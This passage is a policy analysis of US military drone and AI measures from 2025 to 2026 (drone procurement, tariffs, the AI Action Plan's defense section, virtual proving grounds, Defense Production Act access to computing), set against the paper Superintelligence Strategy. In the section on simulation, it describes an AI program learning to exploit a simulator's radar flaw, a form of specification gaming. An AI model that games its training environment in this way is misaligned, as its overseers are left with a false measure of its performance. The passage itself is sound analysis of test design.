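The War Zone's *Pentagon Just Made A Massive, Long Overdue Shift To Arm Its Troops* counts a change in accounting among the most significant parts of the memorandum. Hegseth wrote that small drones "resemble munitions more than high-end airplanes", so the services must classify them as consumables rather than durable property. A unit has to account for any durable property it loses, which discourages it from flying drones where they might crash. It can use up consumables in training as it does ammunition.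 Hegseth also freed small drones from most airworthiness requirements, gave the boards that approve weapons for them 30 days to answer a request, and wanted battery certifications done within a week.

The memorandum says slightly more about autonomy than the order does. It lets colonels test small autonomous drones in controlled environments, but only non-lethal ones. Hegseth also wants units to log data every day so that engineers can retrain the drones' models overnight. He does not say which attacks a person must approve.

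His deadlines run from August 2025 to the end of 2027:

- By 9 August 2025, two offices had to propose ways to finance the industry.
- By 1 September, the Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force had to set up experimental units for small drones.
- By 8 September, the services had to name programs that drones could replace.
- By 8 October, they had to designate at least three national ranges for drone training.
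- By the end of 2026, every squad was to have cheap, expendable drones, with units in the Indo-Pacific first in line.
- By the end of 2027, the United States was to achieve "small UAS domain dominance", which the memorandum does not define.

Klare (2025), in *Pentagon Pursues 'High-Low' Approach to Drone Procurement*, interprets the memorandum as the low-cost half of a plan to buy vast numbers of disposable drones alongside fewer expensive, highly capable unmanned aircraft.

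Neither the order nor the memorandum provides money, but the budget law that Trump signed on 4 July 2025, six days before the memorandum, includes funds to expand the small-drone industry. Hegseth told the services to budget for testing and training, and he asked for options such as direct loans and advance purchase commitments. Such commitments can let a company build a factory before it has sold anything. The order mentions loans only as a way to support exports and does not mention purchase commitments, so Hegseth went beyond his instructions in asking for these options.

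### Which deadlines officials met

The dates below include the order's main civil rule and several duties that affect supply.

| Duty | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a rule for flights beyond the operator's sight | 6 July 2025 | One month late, on 7 August 2025 |
| Publish the final rule | 1 February 2026 | Missed; the FAA sent a final text for White House review on 10 July 2026 |
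| Ask the services which programs drones could replace | 4 September 2025 | Met; Hegseth asked on 10 July 2025 |
| Act to secure the drone supply chain | 4 September 2025 | Met; the Commerce Department opened an investigation on 1 July 2025 |
| Review export controls and amend them as appropriate | 4 September 2025 | Late; interim rule in January 2026, final rule on 13 August 2026 |
| Move the Blue UAS List to the contract management agency | 1 January 2026 | Done by 7 January 2026 at the latest |
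| Give every squad expendable drones | End of 2026 | Not yet due in October 2026 |

The proposed and final versions of the rule on flights beyond the operator's sight were both late. Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight* dates the proposal to 7 August 2025. DroneXL (2026) attributes the later delay to a dispute over which aircraft must give way when a drone and a crewed plane meet at low altitude. The FAA had proposed to change the existing right-of-way rule, and it reopened the comment period twice. Harrison's *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (2026) reports that the final text went to White House reviewers in July 2026. The delay mattered little for the armed forces, whose flights at their own ranges do not depend on the rule.

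DLA Piper's *Two US drone actions reshape export controls and import tariffs* (2026) explains that the old export controls applied to drones that could fly for more than 30 minutes, as most commercial models now can. The Commerce Department eventually raised the threshold to three hours. Companies still need a license to sell the drones this freed from the controls to military users in China, Russia and some other countries.

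The Blue UAS List moved to the contract management agency roughly on time, since a government notice of 7 January 2026 already treats it as that agency's list. GovConWire's *Drone Dominance, Blue Lists and DAWG* reports that officials expect the list to become a full marketplace by 2027.

In 2025 Hegseth told each service to create an independent drone office, and the offices were to compete to find the best ways of buying. He partly reversed this in the Department of War memorandum of June 2026, which put most of the services' drone programs, and every drone marketplace, under a single manager. The memorandum also acknowledges that the United States "has been slow to field these capabilities at scale". That judgment covers the last three years, not just the period since the 2025 memorandum, but it means that a year of new rules had not solved the problem.

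### Restrictions on foreign drones and parts

The broadest restriction came from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which section 7 does not mention. The FCC has to authorize most radio equipment before a company can import or sell it, and drones carry radios. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 had singled out equipment from two Chinese makers, DJI and Autel. Mondaq's *FCC Issues Exemptions, Clarifications for Sweeping Prohibition of Foreign-Made Drones* (2026) reports that in December 2025 an interagency body declared all foreign-made drones and critical components a risk. The next day, 22 December, the FCC added them to its Covered List of equipment that cannot receive new authorizations. The components include motors and batteries, according to Mondaq's *FCC Adds Drones To The Covered List*.

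The government soon narrowed the ban. On 7 January 2026 the DOD cleared drones and parts on the Blue UAS List and those that count as domestic under the federal Buy American standard. That standard generally requires a product to be made in the United States, with domestic components making up more than 65 percent of the component cost. The exemptions originally ran until the start of 2027, but Steptoe's *FCC Adds Drones to the Covered List* gives a new end date of 1 January 2028. In March the FCC also removed four individual products from the ban after the DOD cleared them, as Inside Global Tech's *FCC Updates Covered List to Conditionally Approve the Use of Certain Drones* (2026) reports.

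The DOD's January decision is some evidence that the drone order had an effect outside the agencies it instructed. The DOD cited Executive Order 14307 when it called for an "independent, robust, and resilient domestic drone industrial base" (quoted in Goodwin's *FCC Updates Covered List Based On DoW National Security Determination*, 2026). It also planned to reassess whether imports of foreign products on the Blue UAS List harm American makers. A drone could then lose its exemption because it competes with domestic ones, even if it is secure enough to use.

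The Covered List has two large gaps. Companies may continue to import and sell models that the FCC authorized before the ban. In July 2026 FCC staff proposed to end this for nine companies, though sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026) stresses that the proposal would not ground drones people already own. The list also doesn't bind federal agencies buying drones for government use, as the FCC confirmed in AVweb's *FCC Rolls Back Foreign Drone Ban* (2026). Section 848 and the DOD's own rules therefore still govern military purchases. The FCC's ban can help indirectly by giving American manufacturers more of the civil market.

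The Commerce Department acted on price. Thompson Hine's *President Trump Announces Section 232 Tariffs on Imports of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) traces the tariffs to the investigation of July 2025, which the department opened under a law that allows the president to restrict imports on national security grounds. Trump imposed them more than 13 months later, on 13 August 2026. The rates appear in the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Unmanned Aircraft Systems Components* (2026):

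| Import | Tariff | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Drones over 25 kilograms, drones with thermal cameras, docking stations and some critical components | 100 percent | 3 September 2026 |
| Other drones, up to 25 kilograms | 25 percent | 3 September 2026 |
| Further components | 25 percent | 9 February 2027 |

Products from the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Switzerland face a tariff of at most 15 percent, and British ones 10 percent, if nearly all their critical parts come from the United States or these partners. Superintelligence Strategy leaves open how to treat allied parts. Under Trump's policy, they are acceptable but should cost more than American ones.

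The tariffs also expose a conflict between two of the paper's aims. A state that wants many cheap drones soon needs cheap parts, and many of those now come from abroad. Tariffs on parts make American drones more expensive until domestic factories can replace the imports. Trump tried to soften this effect by delaying some of the duties on components, and none of the tariffs apply to products on the Blue UAS List until February 2027. Companies with approved plans for US factories may import drones and parts free of these duties during construction. It is too early to tell whether these measures are enough, which will depend on how quickly companies can build plants for motors and batteries.

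### Supply, production and crisis communication

The 2025 texts match *Superintelligence Strategy* on domestic supply. They favor American makers, cover components as well as finished drones, and apply to military purchases. Section 848 is the weak point because it leaves out motors and batteries, although Trump's instruction to the Commerce Department was broad enough to include them. Results have lagged well behind these policies. In August 2026 the commerce secretary found that many American drone makers still depended heavily on foreign motors, speed controllers and batteries, and that the industry could not make enough drones to meet national security needs.

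The measures match the Superintelligence Strategy on large-scale production mainly because of the memorandum. The order mentions scaling up production but sets no military target. In the memorandum, Hegseth promised drones for every squad and wanted hundreds of American products approved for purchase, but gave no total. The department later asked companies for more than 300,000 drones (U.S. Army, *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*). Congress was less sure what the industry could deliver. At a Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) hearing in March, a senator said that lawmakers had ordered the Pentagon to set up a working group to assess the small-drone industry's capacity.

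Hegseth also went further than the paper on how to organize forces around drones. He ordered new units, training, and exercises in which units with drones fight each other, and he required the services to report changes to their equipment tables. If the paper's comparison with the tank holds, these instructions may matter more than the purchases.

The two orders and the memorandum do not mention crisis communication about drones. A procurement memorandum is an unlikely place to set up a hotline with Beijing, so that omission alone proves little. But Hegseth's instructions make such communication more necessary. He wants software updates in the field within hours, after an automated security check, and small drones no longer have to meet most airworthiness requirements. Both changes make sense for cheap aircraft that units expect to lose, but they also make a drone more likely to malfunction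 and stray. The first large deliveries are to go to forces in the Indo-Pacific, where a stray American drone is most likely to encounter the Chinese military.

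## July 2025: the defense section of the AI Action Plan

The Action Plan's section "Drive Adoption of AI within the Department of Defense" is about a page long and contains five recommendations. They concern what a large organization needs before it can use AI widely: trained staff, a place to test systems, a list of jobs to automate and enough computing power. None of them mentions drones, weapons or command and control. The recommendations give some advice on how to adopt AI faster. Superintelligence Strategy warns armed forces against slow adoption, but its military section gives no such advice.

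The defense section did not supply money or deadlines. DefenseScoop's *Trump eyes new Pentagon-led 'proving ground' in much-anticipated AI action plan* (2025) noted that the White House did not explicitly assign any of the new tasks to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the Pentagon office that announced the AI company awards that month. If no office is responsible for a recommendation, no official has to explain a failure to carry it out.

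### Staff, colleges and automated work

The White House wants the department to work out which skills it needs to use AI at scale, and then train people in them. Defense One's *How the White House AI plan helps, and hurts, in the race* (2025) suggested this could also help veterans find jobs in workplaces that use AI.

A related recommendation would make the Senior Military Colleges centers of AI research and teaching, with AI courses for students of every subject. These six colleges, including Texas A&M, Norwich University and the Citadel, offer ordinary degrees alongside military training. Breaking Defense confused them with the war colleges, where the armed forces teach experienced officers. The difference affects how soon the armed forces could benefit from the training, because a student who starts a degree now will not command a large unit for well over a decade. The department doesn't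 run these colleges, so it can do little more than offer them money, instructors and research contracts.

The recommendation on automation could change the department much sooner. Officials would develop a process for classifying and evaluating the department's workflows, then use it to list the ones AI should take over first. Breaking Defense notes that "workflow" can refer to war planning as well as paperwork. Once a workflow is successfully automated, the White House wants the department to switch permanently to the AI version as quickly as practicable.

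The plan does not define successful automation or exempt any kind of decision from automation. These omissions matter far more for war plans than for travel claims. None of the five recommendations requires a person to authorize an attack, although the department's older rules on autonomous weapons stayed in force. Superintelligence Strategy warns about a gradual handover to machines, which a standing list of the next jobs to automate would make routine.

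Making the switch to automation permanent is also risky. During a trial of an automated system, the staff who used to do the work can take it back. After a permanent switch, they move to other jobs, and an outage may stop the work altogether. Another of the five recommendations addresses part of this risk by calling for agreements that would give the department priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency, but priority access would not help if the datacenter had lost power.

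In October 2026, the Pentagon started one project of this kind, a trial of AI for classifying and handling military secrets (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). According to a memo, outdated procedures cause "dysfunction" that endangers the department's mission. The trial fits the recommendation, but this does not show that the Action Plan prompted it. Success needs a careful definition, because a single accuracy figure would not distinguish between two kinds of error. If the software marks a document too low, a secret may get out, and if it marks the document too high, a unit may never see information it needs.

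### The virtual proving ground

The White House recommends an "AI & Autonomous Systems Virtual Proving Ground" at the Defense Department. A proving ground is a place where armed forces test weapons, usually a large closed area such as Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. Officials would begin by working out the facility's technical, geographic, security and resource requirements, a step they could complete by writing a report.

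Journalists disagreed on what the White House meant. DefenseScoop called it a new test range. Defense One understood it as a virtual environment that would run continuously, and said the Defense Department had nothing like it, although it had used AI in exercises and in trials of AI pilots against human ones. MeriTalk said its purpose was to test and validate AI but did not say what form it would take. Breaking Defense found the text unclear because "virtual" suggests software, but a simulation would not obviously have geographic requirements. It asked the White House, which did not immediately answer.

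The two words may be compatible. Military trainers distinguish three kinds of exercise. Live exercises use real people and real equipment, virtual ones put real people in simulators, and constructive ones simulate both the people and the equipment. A network can combine all three, so that a real drone over a desert reacts to simulated enemy aircraft, and a facility for such exercises would need both land and software.

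Simulation is most useful for finding rare failures. Suppose a drone's software picks the wrong target once in every 10,000 flights. The chance of seeing at least one failure in 300 live flights is 1 − 0.9999^300, or about 3 percent, so the testers would almost certainly approve the drone. They would need about 30,000 flights for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. A computer can simulate that many overnight, then repeat the flight that went wrong with one detail changed to find the cause.

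Some tests are also impractical on a live range. Heavy jamming can disturb civil aircraft and phones, and rivals can watch by satellite. A service cannot fly a swarm of 10,000 drones before buying them. Most important for this comparison, nobody can rehearse on a live range the "flash war" between automated systems that Superintelligence Strategy warns about. A simulation could at least show whether American systems tend to escalate when an opponent makes an ambiguous move.

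The opponent in such a test is only a guess at how a real enemy would behave. USC ICT's *How ICT Answers the White House AI Action Plan* describes wargames with "doctrinally accurate virtual agents", which behave as an armed force's doctrine prescribes. (ICT is a University of Southern California center that does this work for the government, so it stands to gain from more of it.) Real enemies depart from their doctrine, especially when they are losing. The Pentagon is also unlikely to have the software that a Chinese drone would use to interpret an American one.

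Simulators can also make a task easier than it is in reality. In 2020 an AI program beat an experienced F-16 pilot five to nil in simulated dogfights organized by DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. The simulator gave the program its opponent's exact position, which real sensors cannot reliably provide. A program trained in a simulator may also learn to exploit the simulator's errors. If the simulated radar never detects anything below 50 meters, for example, the program will learn that flying low is safe, and a drone that does this in combat may be detected and shot down.

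The 30,000 simulated flights therefore reveal only failures whose causes the programmers included. If they left out the effect of sea spray on a camera, no number of runs will expose the failures it causes. The usual remedy is to compare the simulator's predictions with live trials and correct the simulator where they differ. This is another reason to think a useful virtual proving ground would also need a physical range.

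### Test environments since July 2025

As of October 2026, the department does not appear to have announced a facility under the name used in the Action Plan. This is only weak evidence that it dropped the idea, since scoping can continue without publicity and offices often rename projects. Several other projects serve parts of the same purpose.

Congress ordered the measure with the firmest legal basis, a task force on AI "sandboxes". The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, enacted in December 2025, required the Defense Department to set it up by April 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534 ("Digital sandbox environments for artificial intelligence")* (2025). The task force ends by January 2030. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* defines the sandboxes as isolated,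 controlled computing environments for experiments, training and development. They mainly give programmers a safe place to run a model and do not by themselves include simulated airspace for drones. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* nevertheless calls them "virtual environments", which sounds close to the Action Plan.

Ender's Foundry is closer to that. The Department of War announced this project, which is meant to speed up AI-enabled simulation, in its January 2026 AI strategy. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* praises the project but describes existing American experiments with AI agents in war planning as small and disconnected. Scale AI sells such agents, so it has reason to want more experiments, but the other projects suggest that it is right that they are disconnected.

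In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for a system to test AI models repeatedly against the government's own benchmarks. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* (2026) reports that the project, called Mystic Depot, should simulate an integrated environment and include tests in which opponents try to make a model fail. It should also measure whether people and AI do better together than either does alone. That comparison is relevant to human approval because it could show whether officers catch the software's mistakes or merely accept its advice.

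In the same month the department chose Istari Digital to build a testbed for mission engineering, which is planning how weapons, sensors and units will combine to do a job. The testbed links live, virtual and constructive environments. *Istari Wins DOW OTA for Mission Engineering Automation Testbed* (Edwards, 2026) puts the award's value at up to $50 million, including possible later phases. Fortune's *Pentagon* page lists an $80 million deal with Code Metal in August 2026 to modernize military wargaming.

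US Special Operations Command is planning a physical proving ground at NASA's Stennis Space Center in Mississippi, according to DefenseScoop's *SOCOM seeks autonomous warfare proving ground* (2026). Officials want to test unmanned systems there "from seabed to low earth orbit", and in a notice of 20 May they also asked for modeling computers and fast links to simulated environments. The site would come closest to combining physical and virtual testing, but officials cited the Pentagon's "Drone Dominance" initiative as their reason for it and were still collecting proposals from companies in the autumn.

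The department's largest request for autonomous systems also involves live testing. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) describes a request for $54.6 billion in research money for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from $225.9 million the year before. An official said the group was already testing systems live with companies and giving them feedback. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes an October 2026 letter on a newer effort, Project Agincourt, whose leaders promise that systems "will not be declared ready on paper". Competitions, exercises and performance in combat are to decide which systems the department buys in quantity.

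Combat results are free of the simulator's errors, but they arrive only after a system is in use. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 flights may first appear in a crisis. Simulation and live trials find different faults, and someone independent has to compare the results. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* warns that the Pentagon has sharply cut its department-wide work on testing major weapons and assessing the risk to civilians. The department could therefore end up with better testing tools but fewer people who are free to report bad results.

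### Secure datacenters

Elsewhere in the plan, the White House recommends new technical standards for high-security AI datacenters, which the department would write with the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and the Commerce Department's standards institute. These sites must withstand attacks by "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", because the White House expects AI to handle some of the government's most sensitive data. It also wants agencies to use classified computing more.

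Superintelligence Strategy, by contrast, recommends that large AI projects stay vulnerable to rivals. The conflict is limited because the White House plan discusses sites where agencies run AI models on secret data, while the paper is mainly concerned with projects that could produce superintelligence. A government could fortify those sites and still leave superintelligence projects exposed.

A rival may not be able to tell whether a classified site is training a model or running one, because the same chips can do both and the site is designed to be hard to inspect. The White House also wants the Pentagon and other agencies to help leading AI developers protect their work against hackers and disloyal employees. If this help kept out the best foreign spies, it would weaken the mutual vulnerability on which MAIM depends. RAND's Michael Mazarr would welcome that, because he wants both countries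 to harden their AI facilities.

The Pentagon has since asked for money to build its own AI computing infrastructure. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* explains that planners worry about whether commercial clouds are secure and would keep running. The request doesn't show that anyone has written the new standards.

### Research, responsible use and evaluation

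The White House wants the armed forces to adopt AI, but it acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a language model produced a particular output, which makes such models hard to rely on "where lives are at stake". It therefore recommends a research program led by DARPA, with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Science Foundation.

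The program would cover three problems. Interpretability means finding out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. AI control means keeping a system within set limits even if the model misbehaves. Adversarial robustness means resistance to inputs designed to mislead the model, such as a pattern painted on a truck so that a drone mistakes it for a bus. The Pentagon would also help organize a hackathon in which academics look for weaknesses in AI systems. Breaking Defense compares the hackathon with "Hack the Pentagon", a competition the department began in the last year of the Obama administration.

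This research would help with the loss of control that Hendrycks and colleagues fear, although their advice to armed forces does not ask for it. The weakness is that the White House wants the armed forces to adopt AI "aggressively" and does not require any use of AI to wait for the research. If interpretability takes ten years, the armed forces may finish permanently automating workflows first.

Until then, the department has to rely on procedures. The White House recommends that the department "continue to refine" its Responsible AI frameworks and toolkits. These began when Mark Esper, a defense secretary in Trump's first term, told the department to follow ethical principles for AI. Under President Biden, officials turned the principles into detailed interactive checklists for people who run AI programs. Breaking Defense found it striking that this work survived when Trump annulled many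 of Biden's other AI directives.

Congress gave the principles further support in December 2025. Section 1533 of the defense authorization act requires a team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, and the Congressional Research Service says the framework must cover compliance with the ethical principles. The Brennan Center, which already considers the Biden-era rules on AI risk inadequate, thinks the administration may nevertheless weaken them. A checklist can also require an official to consider who should approve an attack without requiring anyone's approval.

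CAISI has the leading role in evaluating models. The White House wants it to test whether American frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, because it thinks foreign models will probably soon be able to do whatever American ones can do today. CAISI would also look for backdoors in rivals' models and compare their abilities with those of American ones.

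The plan also recommends that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies regularly compare how far American and foreign security services have adopted AI, and that intelligence agencies give priority to collecting information on foreign frontier AI projects that could affect national security. Superintelligence Strategy puts spying on a rival's AI project on the lowest step of its escalation ladder, and this is the closest the plan comes to the paper's main idea. But the White House mentions none of the higher steps, and a government needs such intelligence whether it wants to sabotage a project, copy it or merely avoid surprise.

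### Drone and robot supply chains

Only one recommendation in the plan deals directly with making drones. It would have the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency bring industry and government together to identify supply-chain problems for American makers of robots and drones. This added little on drones, because the Commerce Department had opened an investigation of drone imports three weeks earlier. The attention to robots was new, and Superintelligence Strategy had also mentioned Chinese robot components as a danger.

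The plan alone only partly matches the paper's advice on supply, because this recommendation covers supply chains and domestic makers but not military purchases. The plan is more generous to allies than the drone order is. It calls for America "and our trusted allies" to be leading manufacturers of drones and robots, and for the Commerce Department and the Pentagon to persuade allies to keep adversaries out of their own defense supply chains. That would address the problem of allied parts that contain Chinese parts, which a preference for American drones leaves unsolved.

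### Dominance and deterrence as aims

The plan opens with a quotation from Trump calling for the United States to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Breaking Defense wrote that the plan "unambiguously frames AI as a winner-take-all competition between great powers". Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state that is losing such a competition to sabotage the leader, because it stands to lose everything and has little reason for restraint.

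There is a good case that the word "dominance" makes no practical difference. A state that only wants to avoid falling behind needs trained staff, test ranges and secure computers just as much as one that wants to dominate. Superintelligence Strategy, which recommends a military buildup but not a monopoly, rests on this assumption. Ylli Bajraktari, president of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that Schmidt founded, welcomed the plan in Defense One as a critical part of "winning the techno-economic competition of the 21st Century". The quoted statement contains no warning about dominance. The paper's premise that no authority stands above states also supports the view that the word matters little. A cautious Chinese planner would count American datacenters and pay little attention to slogans, which a government can change much faster.

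The opposing argument is that a government's stated aims carry more weight because that planner can tell little about a datacenter's purpose from outside. An official in Beijing who wants to prepare attacks on American projects can quote Trump's sentence to colleagues who doubt the need.

The RAND critics Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr hold a version of this view, since they expect each side to misjudge the other's intentions. In a related criticism of the Pentagon's later AI strategy, The Nation (2026) argues that officials who discard rules in the name of military dominance will speed up an AI arms race. That argument supports this case only in part, because it depends more on what the Pentagon does than on how it describes its aims.

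The White House's declared aim of dominance probably matters most for measures that outsiders cannot inspect. It won't make Chinese officials more afraid of AI courses at the Citadel, but it suggests a purpose for a fortified datacenter when they can't see what the datacenter is for. They could also read that aim into intelligence gathering on foreign AI projects, which could be ordinary caution or the first stage of sabotage. Settling the question would require knowing how Chinese officials interpreted the plan in private. Their public statements are poor evidence, since governments also use those to bargain.

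### Evidence of influence

The plan contains no direct evidence that the paper shaped it. Its 30 footnotes cite only laws, presidential orders, agency publications and a speech by Vice President JD Vance, not Superintelligence Strategy. The plan also does not use the words "superintelligence" or "deterrence".

CAIS AF, the advocacy arm of Hendrycks's center, could have influenced the plan through its public submission, but the submission alone does not show that it did. According to DefenseScoop, a senior White House official told reporters that the public responses "ultimately were reflected in the report". But the responses came from groups as different as universities and Hollywood, so the remark does not show whether any particular one had an effect.

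Shared recommendations are also weak evidence that the paper influenced the plan. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls for chips with security features that reveal their location, and the White House recommends exploring location checks on advanced chips. But members of Congress had already introduced a bill on the same idea in May 2025. A shared idea that few others had proposed would be better evidence. The paper's most distinctive ideas are deterrence by sabotage and keeping datacenters vulnerable on purpose. The White House left out the first and recommended something close to the opposite of the second.

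Two of the authors had earlier ties to the government's military AI work. Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a federal body that urged the Pentagon in *Foundations of Future Defense* to lay the foundations for widespread use of AI by 2025. The Action Plan's defense section continues that effort. If Schmidt influenced it, he may well have done so through the commission, years before he wrote about MAIM.

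Wang's connection is commercial. In March 2025, when the paper came out, Lovelace (2025) reported on Thunderforge, a Pentagon program that would use Scale AI's software, along with products from Anduril and Microsoft, to have AI agents simulate wargames. A virtual proving ground could bring such companies more work. Michael Kratsios, one of the three officials who signed the plan, was a managing director at Scale AI before he joined the administration. He would have known the company's views on military AI without reading the paper, but his earlier job does not show that he acted on them.

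Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told Defense One that the plan "reads just like a wish list from Silicon Valley". She objected mainly to the pressure on states to drop their AI rules. The defense section partly fits her description, since it would bring AI and cloud companies more government business. The section fits Hendrycks's part of the paper much less well, because the plan doesn't mention hotlines or human approval of grave attacks.

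## Priority access to computing power in a national emergency

The defense section of the White House's Action Plan recommends that the Defense Department take the lead in making agreements with cloud companies and datacenter operators. These should "codify priority access to computing resources in the event of a national emergency", so that the armed forces can make full use of AI in a major war. Defense One (2025) wrote that the plan "grants" the department this access, which is too strong because companies would first have to sign the agreements.

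The recommendation makes sense if the military's use of AI jumps when fighting starts. *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war* (Ma, 2026) quotes a retired general who thinks a wartime shortage of computing would be "catastrophic". Schmidt's nonprofit, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), reports that the daily volume of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, rose 4,425 percent during Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran, and peaked at 20 billion.

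A small part of one large datacenter could process twenty billion tokens a day. That is about 230,000 tokens a second, which would take about 230 AI chips if each handled 1,000 a second, and a large datacenter holds tens of thousands of chips. The 1,000 figure is a round assumption, and the actual speed varies widely with the model. In such a war, the military would probably run short of computers cleared for secret data rather than chips in general. SCSP expects a war with China to need far more computing than the Pentagon now plans for.

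### What the wording leaves open

The White House does not say who would declare the emergency. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president can declare one alone. More than 40 declarations are in force, mostly as a legal basis for sanctions, and the oldest dates from the Iran hostage crisis of 1979. A contract that used only the phrase "national emergency" could therefore give the military priority even in peacetime. If priority instead required Congress to declare war, it might never take effect, since Congress last did so in 1942. A workable agreement would have to name an official and describe the events that would allow that official to act.

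The recommendation also doesn't specify a quantity or a price. Elsewhere in the plan, the White House wants to help create spot and forward markets for computing, mainly for academics and startups that can't afford long contracts. A forward market would also be useful for emergency access, because it would show what reserving capacity costs before a war starts. The spot price could be many times higher once a war has started.

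Priority access also means that other customers lose capacity. A hospital's records and a shopping chatbot may run in the same data center, and an operator left to choose would probably cut off the customers with the weakest contracts, whether or not their services were the least important.

### Rated orders under the Defense Production Act

Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 already lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts for materials and services and to put them ahead of other work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). He can do this whenever he considers it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", without declaring an emergency.

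The Commerce Department runs a rating system for most industrial goods and services, and the military places most of the rated orders. Ordinary defense orders are rated DO. The DX rating is for a few programs of the highest national priority, such as nuclear missile submarines, and only the defense secretary or his deputy can approve it. If a supplier could not otherwise deliver a rated order on time, it has to fill a DO order before any unrated order, and a DX order before both.

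Suppose the Army sends a cloud company a DO-rated order to use 5,000 chips for one month. The company must accept it, with limited exceptions. If it cannot meet the start date, it must offer the earliest date it can. It may not charge the Army more than it charges for comparable unrated orders. If all its chips are in use, it displaces other customers, and the Act protects it from damages if they sue over the broken contracts. It also passes the rating on to its own suppliers, so an order for replacement cables gets priority too.

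Claiming computing power from the whole industry would be harder. The president can control how a material is distributed across the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that he cannot meet defense needs without causing appreciable hardship in that market. The Congressional Research Service presents these findings as conditions for all of Title I, but the statute requires them only for this broader control, so a single rated order does not need them. An instruction to every cloud company to set aside a third of its chips probably would. The government also can't use the Act to seize a datacenter, because Congress let the power to requisition property lapse in 1953, as the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense notes.

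A rated order can therefore get chips for the military, but the military may not be able to use them for secret work, which needs an approved building, separate networks and staff with clearances. These take months or years to arrange. The best argument for the White House's agreements is that companies could make these arrangements in peacetime. According to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, the AI Action Plan does call for using the Act for another purpose, to invest in advanced manufacturing.

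### Voluntary agreements, and the Act's expiry date

The Act also gives competitors a legal defense against antitrust claims when they plan together how to share out work under a voluntary agreement that officials have approved. In June 2026 Trump authorized Hegseth to use such agreements for munitions. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* quotes a Pentagon official who had been working toward one since around September, and Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* also reports nine months of preparation.

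Cloud companies could use an agreement of this kind to decide in advance which of them would handle the military's work and which would serve the customers displaced by it. They would need to start early, because a nine-month wait would be too long in many wars.

Another weakness of Title I is that it keeps expiring. Most of the Act's powers were due to end on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), an August draft, moved the date to 11 December. Trump signed the stopgap law on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026), and The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defense production among the authorities the law extended. In late October, The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) listed another short extension of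 expiring programs as one of the likely outcomes in December.

The government's power to compel priority orders under the Defense Production Act has lapsed twice in the last 40 years, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025. The first lapse covered the whole Gulf War, and in January 1991 President George H. W. Bush had to sign an order so that officials could issue priority orders under older statutes. The Act's section on voluntary agreements is permanent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), so it would stay in force during a lapse. A contract would also survive a lapse, which is another argument for the White House's approach.

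A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to September 2031 but let the president use Title I only to address a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. The committee in charge approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026. The bill would also limit control of a material's civilian distribution to one year, with a possible 180-day extension (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). If the bill passes, the Pentagon could no longer send a rated order for computing in the tense months before a war, when it would most want to prepare, unless the president had declared a relevant emergency.

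### The Civil Reserve Air Fleet as a model

The armed forces have used contracts to secure civilian capacity for decades. In the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which dates from the early 1950s, airlines pledge particular aircraft and crews to the military. In return they get access to peacetime government business, including charter flights for troops and the chance to compete for federal employees' travel. The military can call on the fleet in three stages, for a regional crisis, a major war and a national mobilization. The head of US Transportation Command can activate each stage with the defense secretary's approval, and the military pays the airlines for the flights.

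Defense secretaries have approved activation of the Civil Reserve Air Fleet three times: for the Gulf War, for the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and for the evacuation of Afghanistan in 2021. In 2021 the department called up only 18 aircraft. They carried evacuees onward from bases outside Afghanistan, while military planes flew into Kabul.

The fleet's rules settle most of the questions the Action Plan leaves open. They specify the official and the amounts in advance, and they work in stages so that a small crisis does not require the whole fleet. SCSP has promoted a "Strategic Compute Reserve" on the same model. Under this proposal, the department would negotiate access to commercial datacenters in advance, and their operators would secure and certify the facilities in peacetime so they could switch to classified work.

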